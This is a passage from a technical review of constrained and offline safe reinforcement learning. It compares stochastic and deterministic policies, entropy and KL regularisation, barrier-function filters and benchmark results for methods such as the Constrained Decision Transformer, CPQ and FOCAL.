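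This depends on how the cost varies with speed. Suppose instead that any speed above 0.4 counts as one violation and speeds up to 0.4 count as none. The best deterministic choice then earns 0.4, while mixing speeds of 0.4 and 1 equally earns 0.7. Liu and colleagues count violations this way, so continuous commands alone don't remove the advantage of randomising on their tasks.

Variation in the state can remove the need to randomise the action. Suppose the car's starting position across the avenue is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the car takes the risky action if it starts below 0.5 and the safe one otherwise. This policy is deterministic, but it takes the risky action half the time because the random starting position replaces the coin flip. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018) prove a general version in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*.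 If no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after any action, then some deterministic policy is optimal (under some further technical conditions). Deterministic physics does not meet this condition, because each action leads to one particular state with certainty.

Such a policy may still be hard to find. Many constrained learners maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. In the two-action example, the best $\lambda$ is 1, but both actions then score exactly 0, so $\lambda$ doesn't determine which one to take. This method also suggests that a reward of 0.5 is achievable, when the best permitted deterministic policy earns 0. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that this gap disappears for deterministic policies under a condition like Feinberg and colleagues', but warns that recovering the best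 policy from the best $\lambda$ can still be difficult.

Randomising has no advantage under a hard limit. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves this for limits that must hold from every situation the controller can reach. A policy that randomises at some point can be split into several policies, each of which always takes one of the possible actions there. Each must satisfy the limit by itself, because the controller may end up on that branch. The best of them gets at least as much reward as their average, so the controller can always use that one without losing reward. In the two-action example, a limit of 0.5 on every run rules out the risky action, so randomised and deterministic policies both get a reward of 0.

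### Why the mean usually earns more

Zheng and colleagues tested the Online Decision Transformer with both sampled and mean actions. The mean action generally led to a higher return, and they sampled only to collect more varied data during fine-tuning.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the reward falls by the squared distance between the action $a$ and the best action $a^*$. A policy whose mean misses $a^*$ by $\delta$ loses $\delta^2$ if it executes the mean, and $\delta^2+\sigma^2$ on average if it samples with standard deviation $\sigma$. Sampling therefore loses an extra $\sigma^2$ on average, whatever the value of $\delta$. At the standard deviation of 0.089 that corresponds to the Online Decision Transformer's entropy floor, the extra loss is 1.6 units per action component over 200 steps.

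A cost that counts violations jumps at the boundary, so sampling can help when the mean action is just past it.

### Training with noise and switching it off

A designer can train a controller with noise and then deploy a deterministic version. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, work out when this is justified under constraints. Their method, C-PG, adds noise to a deterministic policy during training. One version adds fresh noise to every action. The other adds noise to the policy's parameters once per episode, so the controller behaves deterministically within each episode.

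After each batch of trial runs, C-PG adjusts the policy to increase reward minus cost, with the cost weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. It then raises the multiplier if the average cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below. A small penalty of weight $\omega$ on large multipliers stabilises the process. At the end of training, the designer sets the noise to zero.

The justification rests on a bound. Let $J_{\text{noisy}}$ be the expected episode cost with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and $J_{\text{mean}}$ the expected cost without it. Then

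$$|J_{\text{noisy}}-J_{\text{mean}}|\le L\,\sigma\sqrt{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of components that receive noise and $L$ measures how sharply the expected cost responds to changes in them. If $L$ is 50, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the action has two components, the two costs differ by at most 7.1. To be sure that the deployed controller stays below 10, the designer would have to train until the noisy version's cost was below 2.9.

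The bound requires a finite $L$, which a count of violations may not have. Suppose a steering command above 0.4 is always a violation and the mean is very slightly above 0.4. Even if $\sigma$ is tiny, the noisy policy then commits a violation on about half of its steps, while the mean does so on all of them. Random starting positions or random physics can smooth out such jumps in the expected cost.

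Training with noise can also leave a useful margin. If the noisy car is allowed 10 violations in 200 steps, and every step carries the same risk, its mean must stay at least 1.64 standard deviations inside the limit. It then commits no violations when the noise is switched off. But if the risk is uneven, the car could meet the same allowance with means far past the limit on 5 per cent of steps, and switching off the noise would not prevent those violations. This margin comes from penalising cost during training, which the Constrained Decision Transformer does not do.

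Montenegro and colleagues also prove that C-PG approaches the best deterministic policy. They assume, roughly, that the training objective is nearly flat only where the policy is already close to the best. The remaining error includes a term proportional to $\sigma/\omega$. They recommend shrinking both $\sigma$ and $\omega$ in proportion to the desired accuracy, which leaves that term constant, so the published bound does not reach zero. They acknowledge that such low noise may be impractical because it slows learning; in their theorem, halving $\sigma$ quadruples the required training.

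One can also learn a deterministic policy directly, but exploration then depends on randomness in the environment. According to Montenegro and colleagues, the trial-based version of the algorithm in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* needs a number of runs that grows as the eighteenth power of the accuracy, so halving the error would take about 260,000 times as many runs. For C-PG, the factor is at most about 256, although the two results rest on different assumptions.

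Switching off the noise rarely did harm in the experiments. It changed almost nothing on a small grid. On a simple linear control problem with noisy actions, it lowered the cost enough for the deterministic policies to meet the limit consistently. In a simulated robot task where the controller managed both velocity and acceleration, the deterministic versions violated the constraint less.

Montenegro and colleagues then varied the noise on two simulated robots, Swimmer and Hopper, using variances from 0.01 to 1 and five runs for each. The more noise they used in training, the more the cost changed when they switched it off. The best deterministic controllers came from an intermediate amount of noise, and too much noise in the parameters damaged learning.

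However, these tasks favour the mean. The cost on Swimmer and Hopper was the motors' energy use, which random movements increase. If energy is the sum of squared commands, noise with a variance of 0.1 adds 10 units per motor over a 100-step episode, whatever the mean is. None of the costs measured whether the robot crossed a forbidden boundary. The learners also discovered these costs by trial, so the experiments don't show what happens when the mean is an unsafe action missing from a dataset.

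For a boundary, the closest support is Massiani and colleagues' theorem about the most probable action. The theorem also requires the learner to know the consequences of failure.

### Forty Atari players

Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, compared eleven rules for choosing a trained controller's actions without retraining it. They trained 40 PPO agents with a small entropy bonus, five for each of eight Atari games, and tested each agent for 100 episodes under each rule.

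One rule always took the most probable action. Five others divided the network's scores by a *sampling temperature* $T$ before turning them into probabilities. $T$ is set at test time and is separate from the training temperature $\alpha$. At $T=1$ the agent samples from the policy it learned. Lower values concentrate the probability on the most probable actions, and higher values spread it out. The remaining rules flattened the probabilities in another way or removed the least likely actions. The table gives average scores for the main rules.

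| Game | Most probable action | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 984 | 1,106 | 1,056 | 733 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 90.8 |
| Breakout | 154 | 198 | 242 | 205 | 96 |
| Enduro | 775 | 787 | 780 | 678 | 407 |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,803 | 31,318 | 19,290 | 13,740 | 8,113 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
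| Qbert | 3,894 | 3,778 | 3,440 | 2,405 | 844 |

Jang and colleagues report that the deterministic rule was best in three games and that some rule with low to moderate entropy was best in the other five. That comparison favours randomness because it sets one deterministic rule against the best of ten random ones. In Enduro, the winning margin of 12 points is about one standard error, even if all 500 episodes were independent. The deterministic rule beat sampling from the learned policy at $T=1$ in five games and lost to it in three.

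In Breakout, sampling at $T=0.5$ raised the average score by 57 per cent and the worst episode's score from 6 to 22, which is too large a gain to dismiss. The scores fell into a low group and a high group, and the sampling agents were in the low group less often. We would expect this if the deterministic agent sometimes got stuck in a loop, like the controller in Ghosh and colleagues' example that keeps trying the same locked door.

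The study measured reward, not safety, but its worst episodes are somewhat relevant to safety. In Qbert, the lowest score fell from 800 to 125 when the agents sampled at $T=1$, and in Pong it fell from 21 to 14. In Kung-Fu Master, sampling at $T=0.5$ lowered the average score but raised the lowest score from 3,400 to 8,000.

Jang and colleagues emphasise that randomness made scores less stable, and cite a rise in Pong's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) from 0 to 2.90. The rule that gave 2.90 averaged only 2.8 points, so most of the rise comes from dividing by a mean close to zero. At $T=2$ the coefficient was 0.38.

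They also found that unlikely actions usually turned out worse than the agent's value estimate for the state, and they concluded that the estimates were overfitted to common actions. This doesn't follow, because even a perfect estimate would be higher than the results of those actions. The estimate averages over what the policy normally does, and when a policy avoids an action, it is usually because the action is worse. The finding does illustrate the risk of sampling from the tails of a competent policy.

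They advise tuning how random the policy is at test time, starting with the deterministic rule or a low sampling temperature. That is sensible for a game, but a controller trained offline can only be tuned this way in a simulator or in supervised trials. For a safety-critical machine, the setting with the lowest risk may also differ from the one with the highest reward.

### Sampling only from safe actions

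If the designer knows which actions are safe, the controller can sample without any risk of drawing an unsafe one. Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, define $C(s)$ as the set of actions that keep the machine inside a safe region at the next step. They then cut off the rest of the policy's distribution and rescale what remains:

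$$\pi^C(a|s)=\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(C(s)|s)}\ \text{ for } a\in C(s),\qquad \pi^C(a|s)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $\pi(C(s)|s)$ is the probability that the original policy draws a safe action. The simplest way to sample from the new distribution is to draw from the original policy until an action is safe. If commands above 0.4 are unsafe and the policy has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the first draw is nearly always safe. If the mean is 0.5 instead, it takes about six draws on average. If the standard deviation is also reduced to 0.02, it takes about 3.5 million, too many for a machine that has to act many times a second.

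Suttle and colleagues avoid this delay in their experiments by using a Beta distribution, which is confined to a fixed interval. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and rescales it to the safe range. When there are several commands, it first finds the largest box that fits inside the safe set.

If the machine starts in the safe region and $C(s)$ is correct, it never leaves that region in training or in use, however badly the network has learned. No risk therefore accumulates over an episode. Suttle and colleagues also prove that training converges, though possibly to only a locally optimal policy.

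The safety comes from the cut-off, so the controller can benefit without sampling. The mean of the truncated distribution is also safe if the safe commands form a single interval, but it can be unsafe if they form two, as with the post in the avenue.

All this requires a great deal of knowledge. Suttle and colleagues assume that $C(s)$ is known in every state and leave learning it to future work. It must also never be empty or vanishingly small, so the safe region has to exclude states from which a violation is already unavoidable. For a drone avoiding an obstacle, they used the exact equations of motion and the obstacle's position and shape. From these they built a *control barrier function* $h$, which is positive at a safe distance and negative too close to the obstacle. They allow only accelerations that satisfy

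$$\ddot h+8\dot h+6h\ge 0,$$

where the dots are rates of change over time. For a drone flying straight at a wall, take $h$ to be the distance in metres. At 2 metres and a speed of 1 metre per second, the condition permits an acceleration towards the wall of up to 4 metres per second squared. At 1 metre and the same speed, the drone must brake at 2 metres per second squared or more. If its motors can't do that, no permitted action is left.

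The drone learned to fly around the obstacle to its goal and stayed safe throughout training. A Gaussian policy with a filter that moved unsafe commands into the safe set also stayed safe, but it failed to reach the goal when the obstacle was directly in its way. Suttle and colleagues found that truncated sampling kept a pendulum within the required 0.5 radians of upright and learned faster than an ordinary Gaussian policy. The Gaussian policy had no information about the limit, so most of that difference comes from knowing $C(s)$.

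### What to report

A report on a controller with a stochastic policy should state whether the tests used sampled actions, the mean or the mode, and how wide the distribution was. Ideally, it should also compare results for the same trained network with and without sampling, which the Constrained Decision Transformer ablation does not do.

The report should also describe the distribution of episode costs, because an average can hide many bad episodes, as with the car that drives fast 40 per cent of the time. Useful figures include the share of episodes above the threshold, the share with any violation, and the worst cost observed.

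*Safe-CDT* reports violation rates alongside average costs for Constrained Decision Transformers in changed environments. In its main test, the average cost was 8.56 with a budget of 30. Even with an average that low, more than a quarter of episodes could have exceeded the budget, so the violation rate is needed to show how often that happened.

The number of test episodes also matters. Liu and colleagues used 60 for each result in their ablation. Even if none of 60 independent episodes contained a violation, the true share of episodes with violations could be as high as 4.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

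## How does the defence compare with keeping actions inside the data or filtering them?

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading probability across actions, including actions that no driver in the data took. Other offline methods penalise such actions, assume that they lead to bad outcomes, or check each command before the machine executes it. Most of these methods can also use a stochastic policy, so they can often be combined with the defence.

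### Entropy with a penalty attached

Write $\beta(a|s)$ for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The usual measure of how far a policy $\pi$ departs from it is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of $\log(\pi/\beta)$ over actions drawn from $\pi$. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=-H(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log\beta(a|s)].$$

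*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to keep a controller close to its recorded data. When the learner minimises the divergence, the first term gives it an entropy bonus and the second penalises it for giving probability to actions that are rare in that data.

In Liu and colleagues' three-action example, the third action has a true cost of 10. Suppose it now makes up 1 per cent of the recorded actions, and the other two make up 49.5 per cent each.

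| Policy | Entropy | Penalty for rare actions | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ and $a_2$, half each | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| $a_2$ and $a_3$, half each | 0.69 | 2.65 | 1.96 |
| Always $a_2$ | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always $a_3$ | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The first two policies have the same entropy, so they receive the same entropy bonus, but the first has a much lower KL divergence. If the recordings did not contain $a_3$, any policy that ever took it would have an infinite divergence.

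Now suppose the learner maximises reward, the three actions have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the learner wrongly believes that all three are harmless. With an entropy bonus, each action's probability is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, as before. With a penalty of $\alpha$ times the KL divergence instead, the probability is proportional to $\beta\,e^{r/\alpha}$.

| Temperature α | Expected cost with an entropy bonus | Expected cost with a KL penalty |
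|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.14 |
| Very high | 3.3 | 0.10 |

At high temperatures, the entropy bonus pushes the policy towards choosing actions uniformly at random, while the KL penalty pushes it towards imitating the recorded drivers. But the KL penalty can be too weak. Below a temperature of about 0.26, $a_3$ becomes more likely than $a_2$ because its extra reward outweighs its rarity.

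The KL penalty also depends on how rare an action is, which may be unrelated to how dangerous it is. Suppose all three rewards are equal and the costs are reversed, so that the two common actions cost 10 and the rare one is safe. The rare action might be braking, for example, if the recorded drivers were reckless. Random choice then has an expected cost of 6.7, compared with 9.9 under the KL penalty.

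#### The direction of the divergence

The Constrained Decision Transformer's loss also contains a divergence, but in the opposite direction. Its imitation term, the average of $-\log\pi$ over recorded actions, equals $\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant. This divergence mainly penalises a policy for giving low probability to actions the drivers took. With the entropy term added at a weight of 0.5, the best policy in the example takes $a_3$ about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the recorded drivers. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$ alone would keep the probability of $a_3$ at 1 per cent, even though that divergence includes an entropy bonus.

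The direction of the KL divergence also matters for the post in the middle of the avenue. Suppose half of the recorded sideways shifts cluster around −1 and half around +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Imitation fits a Gaussian centred on 0, so the mean action hits the post. For that Gaussian, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$ is 3.7, while for a narrow Gaussian around +1 it is 0.69. A learner that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$ would therefore fit one of the two clusters, and its mean action would be safe. Guo and colleagues use this direction because it favours a single peak, although they note that it is harder to optimise.

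### Staying close to the recorded actions

Guo and colleagues' method, DRCORL, first trains a diffusion model to imitate the behaviour policy, then trains a Gaussian policy to earn reward while staying close to that model. The diffusion model gives the direction in which recorded actions become more common, and each training step moves the Gaussian policy partly in that direction. Only the Gaussian policy runs on the machine, because diffusion models produce actions slowly.

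A second mechanism handles safety by estimating the policy's cost with several networks and adding a margin that grows with their disagreement. If the adjusted estimate is well below the cost limit, the program trains the policy to increase reward. If it is well above, the program trains the policy to reduce cost. In between, the program combines the two update directions, removing the part of each that works against the other.

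In the practical version, Guo and colleagues fix the Gaussian's variance. This also fixes its entropy, so the entropy term of the identity has no effect on training and only the pull towards recorded actions remains. Bai and colleagues similarly prove that a KL penalty that keeps a fixed-variance Gaussian policy close to an expert has the same effect as giving the expert's recorded runs extra weight in ordinary imitation.

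Guo and colleagues also bound the cost of a policy that stays close to its data. If the divergence is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, in both directions, then

$$V_c(\pi)\le V_c(\beta)+\frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma A)\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V_c$ is the expected discounted cost, $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $A$ measures how the two policies' actions differ in cost. Take $\gamma=0.99$, $c_{\max}=1$ and, to keep things simple, $A=0$. A divergence of 0.0001 then allows an extra cost of 141, although the discounted cost can never exceed 100. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, a divergence that small corresponds to moving the mean by 0.0014. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing in practice. Even a tight version would only promise that the controller is about as safe as the recorded drivers.

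#### Neighbourhoods of recorded actions

Mao and colleagues divide methods for keeping actions near the data into four kinds. A *density constraint*, such as a KL penalty, keeps the whole distribution close to the behaviour policy, which limits improvement if most of the recorded behaviour is poor. A *support constraint* allows any action the behaviour policy might take, even rarely, but requires an accurate model of that policy. A *sample constraint* allows only recorded actions. Their own *neighbourhood constraint* allows any action within a set distance of a recorded one, and needs no model of the behaviour policy.

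The ANQ algorithm gives each recorded action its own search radius, proportional to $e^{-kA}$, where $A$ is the action's estimated advantage over the typical action in that state and $k$ is a setting. With $k=1$, an action with an advantage of −1 gets 2.7 times the standard radius, and an action with an advantage of +1 gets 0.37 times. The learner therefore searches more widely around poor actions, where there is more room for improvement, and stays close to good ones. One network finds the best small change to each recorded action, and a second network learns to imitate the improved actions.

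ANQ scored a total of 1,195 on 15 simulated locomotion datasets, compared with 1,140 for the best support-constraint method and 1,041 for the best sample-constraint method. On six maze datasets it scored 442, and the best other method scored 392. When Mao and colleagues made the neighbourhoods too large, value estimates rose and sometimes diverged, as expected from extrapolation error.

ANQ's final policy is deterministic, so a controller can avoid much of the harm from out-of-distribution actions without randomness, at least as measured by reward.

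Mao and colleagues did not include safety constraints, and adding them without changing the radius rule could be dangerous. A cautious action often earns little reward, so the rule would give it a large neighbourhood. If a recorded driver steered at 0.35 and commands above 0.4 take the car over the line, a radius of 0.1 would permit a command of 0.45. A safe version would have to base the radius on estimated constraint violations as well as reward.

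### Assuming that unfamiliar actions are costly

An older approach does not restrict the policy directly but makes its cost estimates pessimistic. In constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, the learner assigns high costs to out-of-distribution actions and to those known to be unsafe. It then learns reward values only from actions whose estimated cost is acceptable. In the three-action example, $a_3$ would get a high estimated cost because it is missing from the data, and the learner would ignore its high reward.

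This directly addresses the error in the example, and it works equally well for deterministic and stochastic policies. However, the right amount of pessimism is hard to set. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) point out in *V-OCBF* that the artificial costs can distort the value estimates and make the policy generalise less well.

The results support this concern. In Liu and colleagues' 2023 Constrained Decision Transformer paper, CPQ's normalised cost was at most 0.14 on three tasks, but 4.28 and 9.67 on the two drone tasks. In their 2024 benchmark, CPQ stayed far below the cost limit on all nine driving tasks, but its average normalised reward on them was −0.06, lower than that of the worst recorded run. Its cost was 12.51 on a task in which a simulated car has to press buttons.

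Liu and colleagues explain why errors in cost estimates are so harmful. A learner that overestimates every reward by 5 still ranks the same action best, but it compares the estimated cost with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 10 and the learner underestimates a true cost of 12 as 9, it treats an unsafe policy as safe. If it overestimates a true cost of 8 as 11, it gives up reward unnecessarily. The Constrained Decision Transformer avoids cost estimates by imitating runs whose total cost is known.

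### Drawing several actions and discarding the dangerous ones

A controller can also draw several candidate actions and execute one that passes a check. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines such a check with staying near the data. Its method, FOCAL, learns a hazard score for each state and action. The score estimates the worst constraint violation still to come if the controller acts as safely as possible after that action. It is −1 if no violation lies ahead, and anything above 0 counts as unsafe.

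The policy is a network that turns random numbers into actions. One term in its training objective keeps the output close to the recorded action. A second term moves the output towards higher reward in states that look safe and towards a lower hazard score in states that look unsafe, so no single update has to balance reward against danger.

In use, the controller draws 16 candidate actions, discards those with a hazard score above 0 and executes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it executes the candidate with the lowest hazard score.

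A policy's spread is much more useful with a filter that checks sampled actions than without one. Suppose a Gaussian steering policy has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and commands above 0.4 are unsafe. A single draw has only a 16 per cent chance of being safe, but 16 draws have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one safe command. With a standard deviation of 0.02, even 16 draws would almost never include one.

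This assumes that the hazard score is right. If all 16 candidates are unsafe and the check independently misses each one 5 per cent of the time, at least one gets through 56 per cent of the time, and the controller then executes an unsafe action. More candidates give the check more chances to fail, and candidates far from the data are probably the hardest to judge.

FOCAL also reduces the spread of its random numbers near danger. Their standard deviation is 1 in states with a hazard score of −1, 0.4 at a score of −0.4, and a minimum of 0.1 close to the boundary and beyond it. An entropy bonus with a constant weight rewards randomness equally in safe and dangerous states. Keswani and colleagues compared FOCAL's rule with fixed standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 on four tasks, using the same check each time. The varying spread met the cost limit on all four, and no fixed spread that met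 the limit on a task earned more reward there.

That comparison changes only the spread, so it is more direct evidence about randomness than most comparisons between whole methods. It favours a spread that depends on danger, but does not include a deterministic policy.

### Correcting the command

A filter can instead correct a single command. Tayal and colleagues learn a control barrier function from recordings, whereas Suttle and colleagues' truncated sampling used one built from known equations of motion. Let $\ell(x)$ be negative exactly when state $x$ breaks the rule. The barrier $B$ looks ahead:

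$$B(x_t)=\min\Big\{\ell(x_t),\ \max_{u}B(x_{t+1})\Big\},$$

where $u$ is the command. Suppose a recorded car passes 3, 2 and 1 metres from an obstacle and then hits it, and let $\ell$ be the distance, or −1 for a collision. If the recordings show no way out, all of these states get a barrier value of −1. If another driver braked from the same state at 2 metres and stopped at 1 metre, the states at 3 and 2 metres get a value of 1 instead.

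Taking the maximum over all commands would require values for commands that nobody recorded. Tayal and colleagues therefore use only recorded steps and give more weight to those with the better outcomes. At every step in use, the filter finds the command closest to the controller's choice that satisfies

$$\dot B+k(B)\ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the barrier's rate of change and $k$ is an increasing function with $k(0)=0$. The barrier may fall while it is high, but it must not fall below zero. To work out $\dot B$, the filter uses a model of the vehicle's motion, also learned from the recordings.

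Tayal and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle. They started with a controller that imitated the recordings and ran 500 episodes with each of five random seeds.

| Controller | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 48.9% | 20.5 |
| FISOR | 95.8% | 52.3 |
| Imitation with the learned filter | 98.3% | 54.9 |
| The same filter with the true equations of motion | 99.5% | 55.9 |

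The filter made an unsafe controller much safer without reducing its reward, but 1.7 per cent of episodes were still unsafe. Tayal and colleagues' guarantee holds only when the barrier and the model of the motion are exact, so it does not cover the learned versions.

The barrier also depends on the recordings. If no recorded state breaks the rule, every value of $\ell$ in the data is non-negative, and so is the barrier calculated from those values. The filter then has no example of a state to avoid.

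#### Should the learner know about the filter?

When a controller trains with a filter in place, the designer can treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the first case, the learner only observes what happens after it issues a command. In the second, it calculates how changing its command would change the filtered command. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches.

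Both arrangements lose information. If commands above 0.4 are unsafe, the filter turns 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 into 0.4, so all three earn the same reward. A deterministic policy that outputs 0.7 therefore gets no signal to move towards 0.2, even if 0.2 would be much better.

A stochastic policy can sometimes escape, because some of its draws may already be below 0.4. This spread helps the controller learn, but the filter is what keeps it safe here. With a mean of 0.7, about one draw in 740 falls below 0.4 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 16 per cent do if it is 0.3.

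A filter can be treated as part of the environment or placed inside the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements are equivalent for A2C, an algorithm that trains a stochastic policy and estimates only the value of states. In their experiments, A2C also earned the same return either way. With TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on three of four tasks, and some runs with the filter inside the policy failed to learn.

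Penalising commands in proportion to how far the filter moved them solved much of this problem. With the better of two such penalties, the version with the filter inside the policy did at least as well as the other version, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. These learners learned by trial and error and had a correct set of safe commands from the start, which an offline learner usually lacks.

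A filter can also make the policy's entropy a poor measure of how much the executed actions vary. If the filter caps actions at 0.4 and the policy has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the filter changes 84 per cent of the policy's draws to 0.4. The entropy bonus would still reward the policy's original spread, although the machine repeats the same command most of the time.

### The Constrained Decision Transformer against its rivals

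Liu and colleagues (2023) compare their method with several others on five tasks. One of the simplest imitates only the recorded runs that met the cost limit. Another, BCQ-Lag, adds a cost penalty to Fujimoto and colleagues' method for keeping actions near the data.

| Method | Average reward | Average normalised cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 82.99 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
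| Imitation of safe runs only | 71.04 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| CPQ | 75.92 | 2.84 | 3 of 5 |
| BCQ-Lag | 79.47 | 2.67 | 0 of 5 |

Imitating safe runs was as reliable as the Constrained Decision Transformer and needs no entropy term. It earned 12 points less reward on average, but just over half of that gap comes from Drone-Run, where it scored 32.73 and the Constrained Decision Transformer scored 63.64. It also incurred little more than half the cost, so some of the lost reward may be due to greater caution. Its cost limit is fixed during training, unlike the Constrained Decision Transformer's.

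The method did less well in later studies, which tested it on more tasks. The next table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost stayed within the limit.

| Study | Constrained Decision Transformer | CPQ | Most reliable method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Constrained Decision Transformer and imitation of safe runs, 5 of 5 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 21 of 38 | 20 of 38 | Imitation of safe runs, 31 of 38 |
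| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | DRCORL, 4 of 4 |
| Keswani and colleagues, 2026 | 10 of 26 | 12 of 26 | FOCAL and FISOR, 26 of 26 |

In the 2024 benchmark, the Constrained Decision Transformer struggled most in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of robot tasks with longer episodes, where it was safe on 9 of 21 tasks. Liu and colleagues say that it outperformed imitation of safe runs on most tasks. It earned more reward on 15 of the 18 tasks where both methods were safe. But the rule in their 2023 paper ranks any safe method above any unsafe one, and ranks two unsafe methods by cost. By that rule, the Constrained Decision Transformer ranks higher on 20 of the 38 tasks and imitation on 17, with one tie.

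They also chose the algorithms' settings by testing controllers in the simulators. Someone with only recordings could not do that, so all the benchmark's results may be somewhat optimistic.

#### Why the studies disagree

The cost limits explain part of the decline. For tasks like those in the 2023 paper, Keswani and colleagues set the limit at 5 instead of the original 10. Under this limit, the Constrained Decision Transformer was safe on only one of the five original tasks, Drone-Run. On three of the others it committed more violations per episode than in 2023, even though the limit was stricter. The method does not seem to follow a low cost target reliably, although differences between training runs could also contribute.

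The limits can't explain everything, however. Guo and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues both used a limit of 10 for four tasks in which a simulated robot must not exceed a speed limit. These are the normalised costs that they and the 2024 benchmark give for the Constrained Decision Transformer:

| Robot | 2024 benchmark | Guo and colleagues | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.39 | 6.04 | 0.91 |
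| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.55 |
| Hopper | 0.61 | 1.12 | 0.72 |
| Walker | 0.06 | 1.95 | 0.12 |

It failed on all four tasks in one study and passed on all four in the other two. Guo and colleagues did not tune it beyond the benchmark's default settings, which may have put it at a disadvantage against their own method. CPQ's results vary as much, with a normalised cost on Hopper of 0 in Guo and colleagues' study and 15.02 in Keswani and colleagues'.

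The error margins don't resolve the question either. For 25 of the 26 tasks, Keswani and colleagues report the same standard deviation for the Constrained Decision Transformer's cost as the 2024 benchmark. The average costs and the limits differ, so these standard deviations probably don't measure the noise in the new results.

FOCAL was still safe on far more tasks than the Constrained Decision Transformer, all 26 compared with 10. FOCAL's advantage is mainly in safety. On the ten tasks where both were safe, the Constrained Decision Transformer earned more reward on five, less on four and the same on one.

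#### Randomness on both sides

None of these comparisons tests a stochastic policy against an otherwise identical deterministic one. DRCORL and Bai and colleagues' successor to the Constrained Decision Transformer use Gaussian policies, FOCAL draws random candidates, and FISOR uses a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise. Among the newer methods, only ANQ has a final policy that is deterministic by design, and it has no safety constraint. Tayal and colleagues' filter can filter commands from either a stochastic or a deterministic controller.

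The methods that were safe most often therefore used recorded violations to learn which actions are dangerous, rather than removing randomness. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, which had no recorded violations, FISOR was no longer safe on any task.
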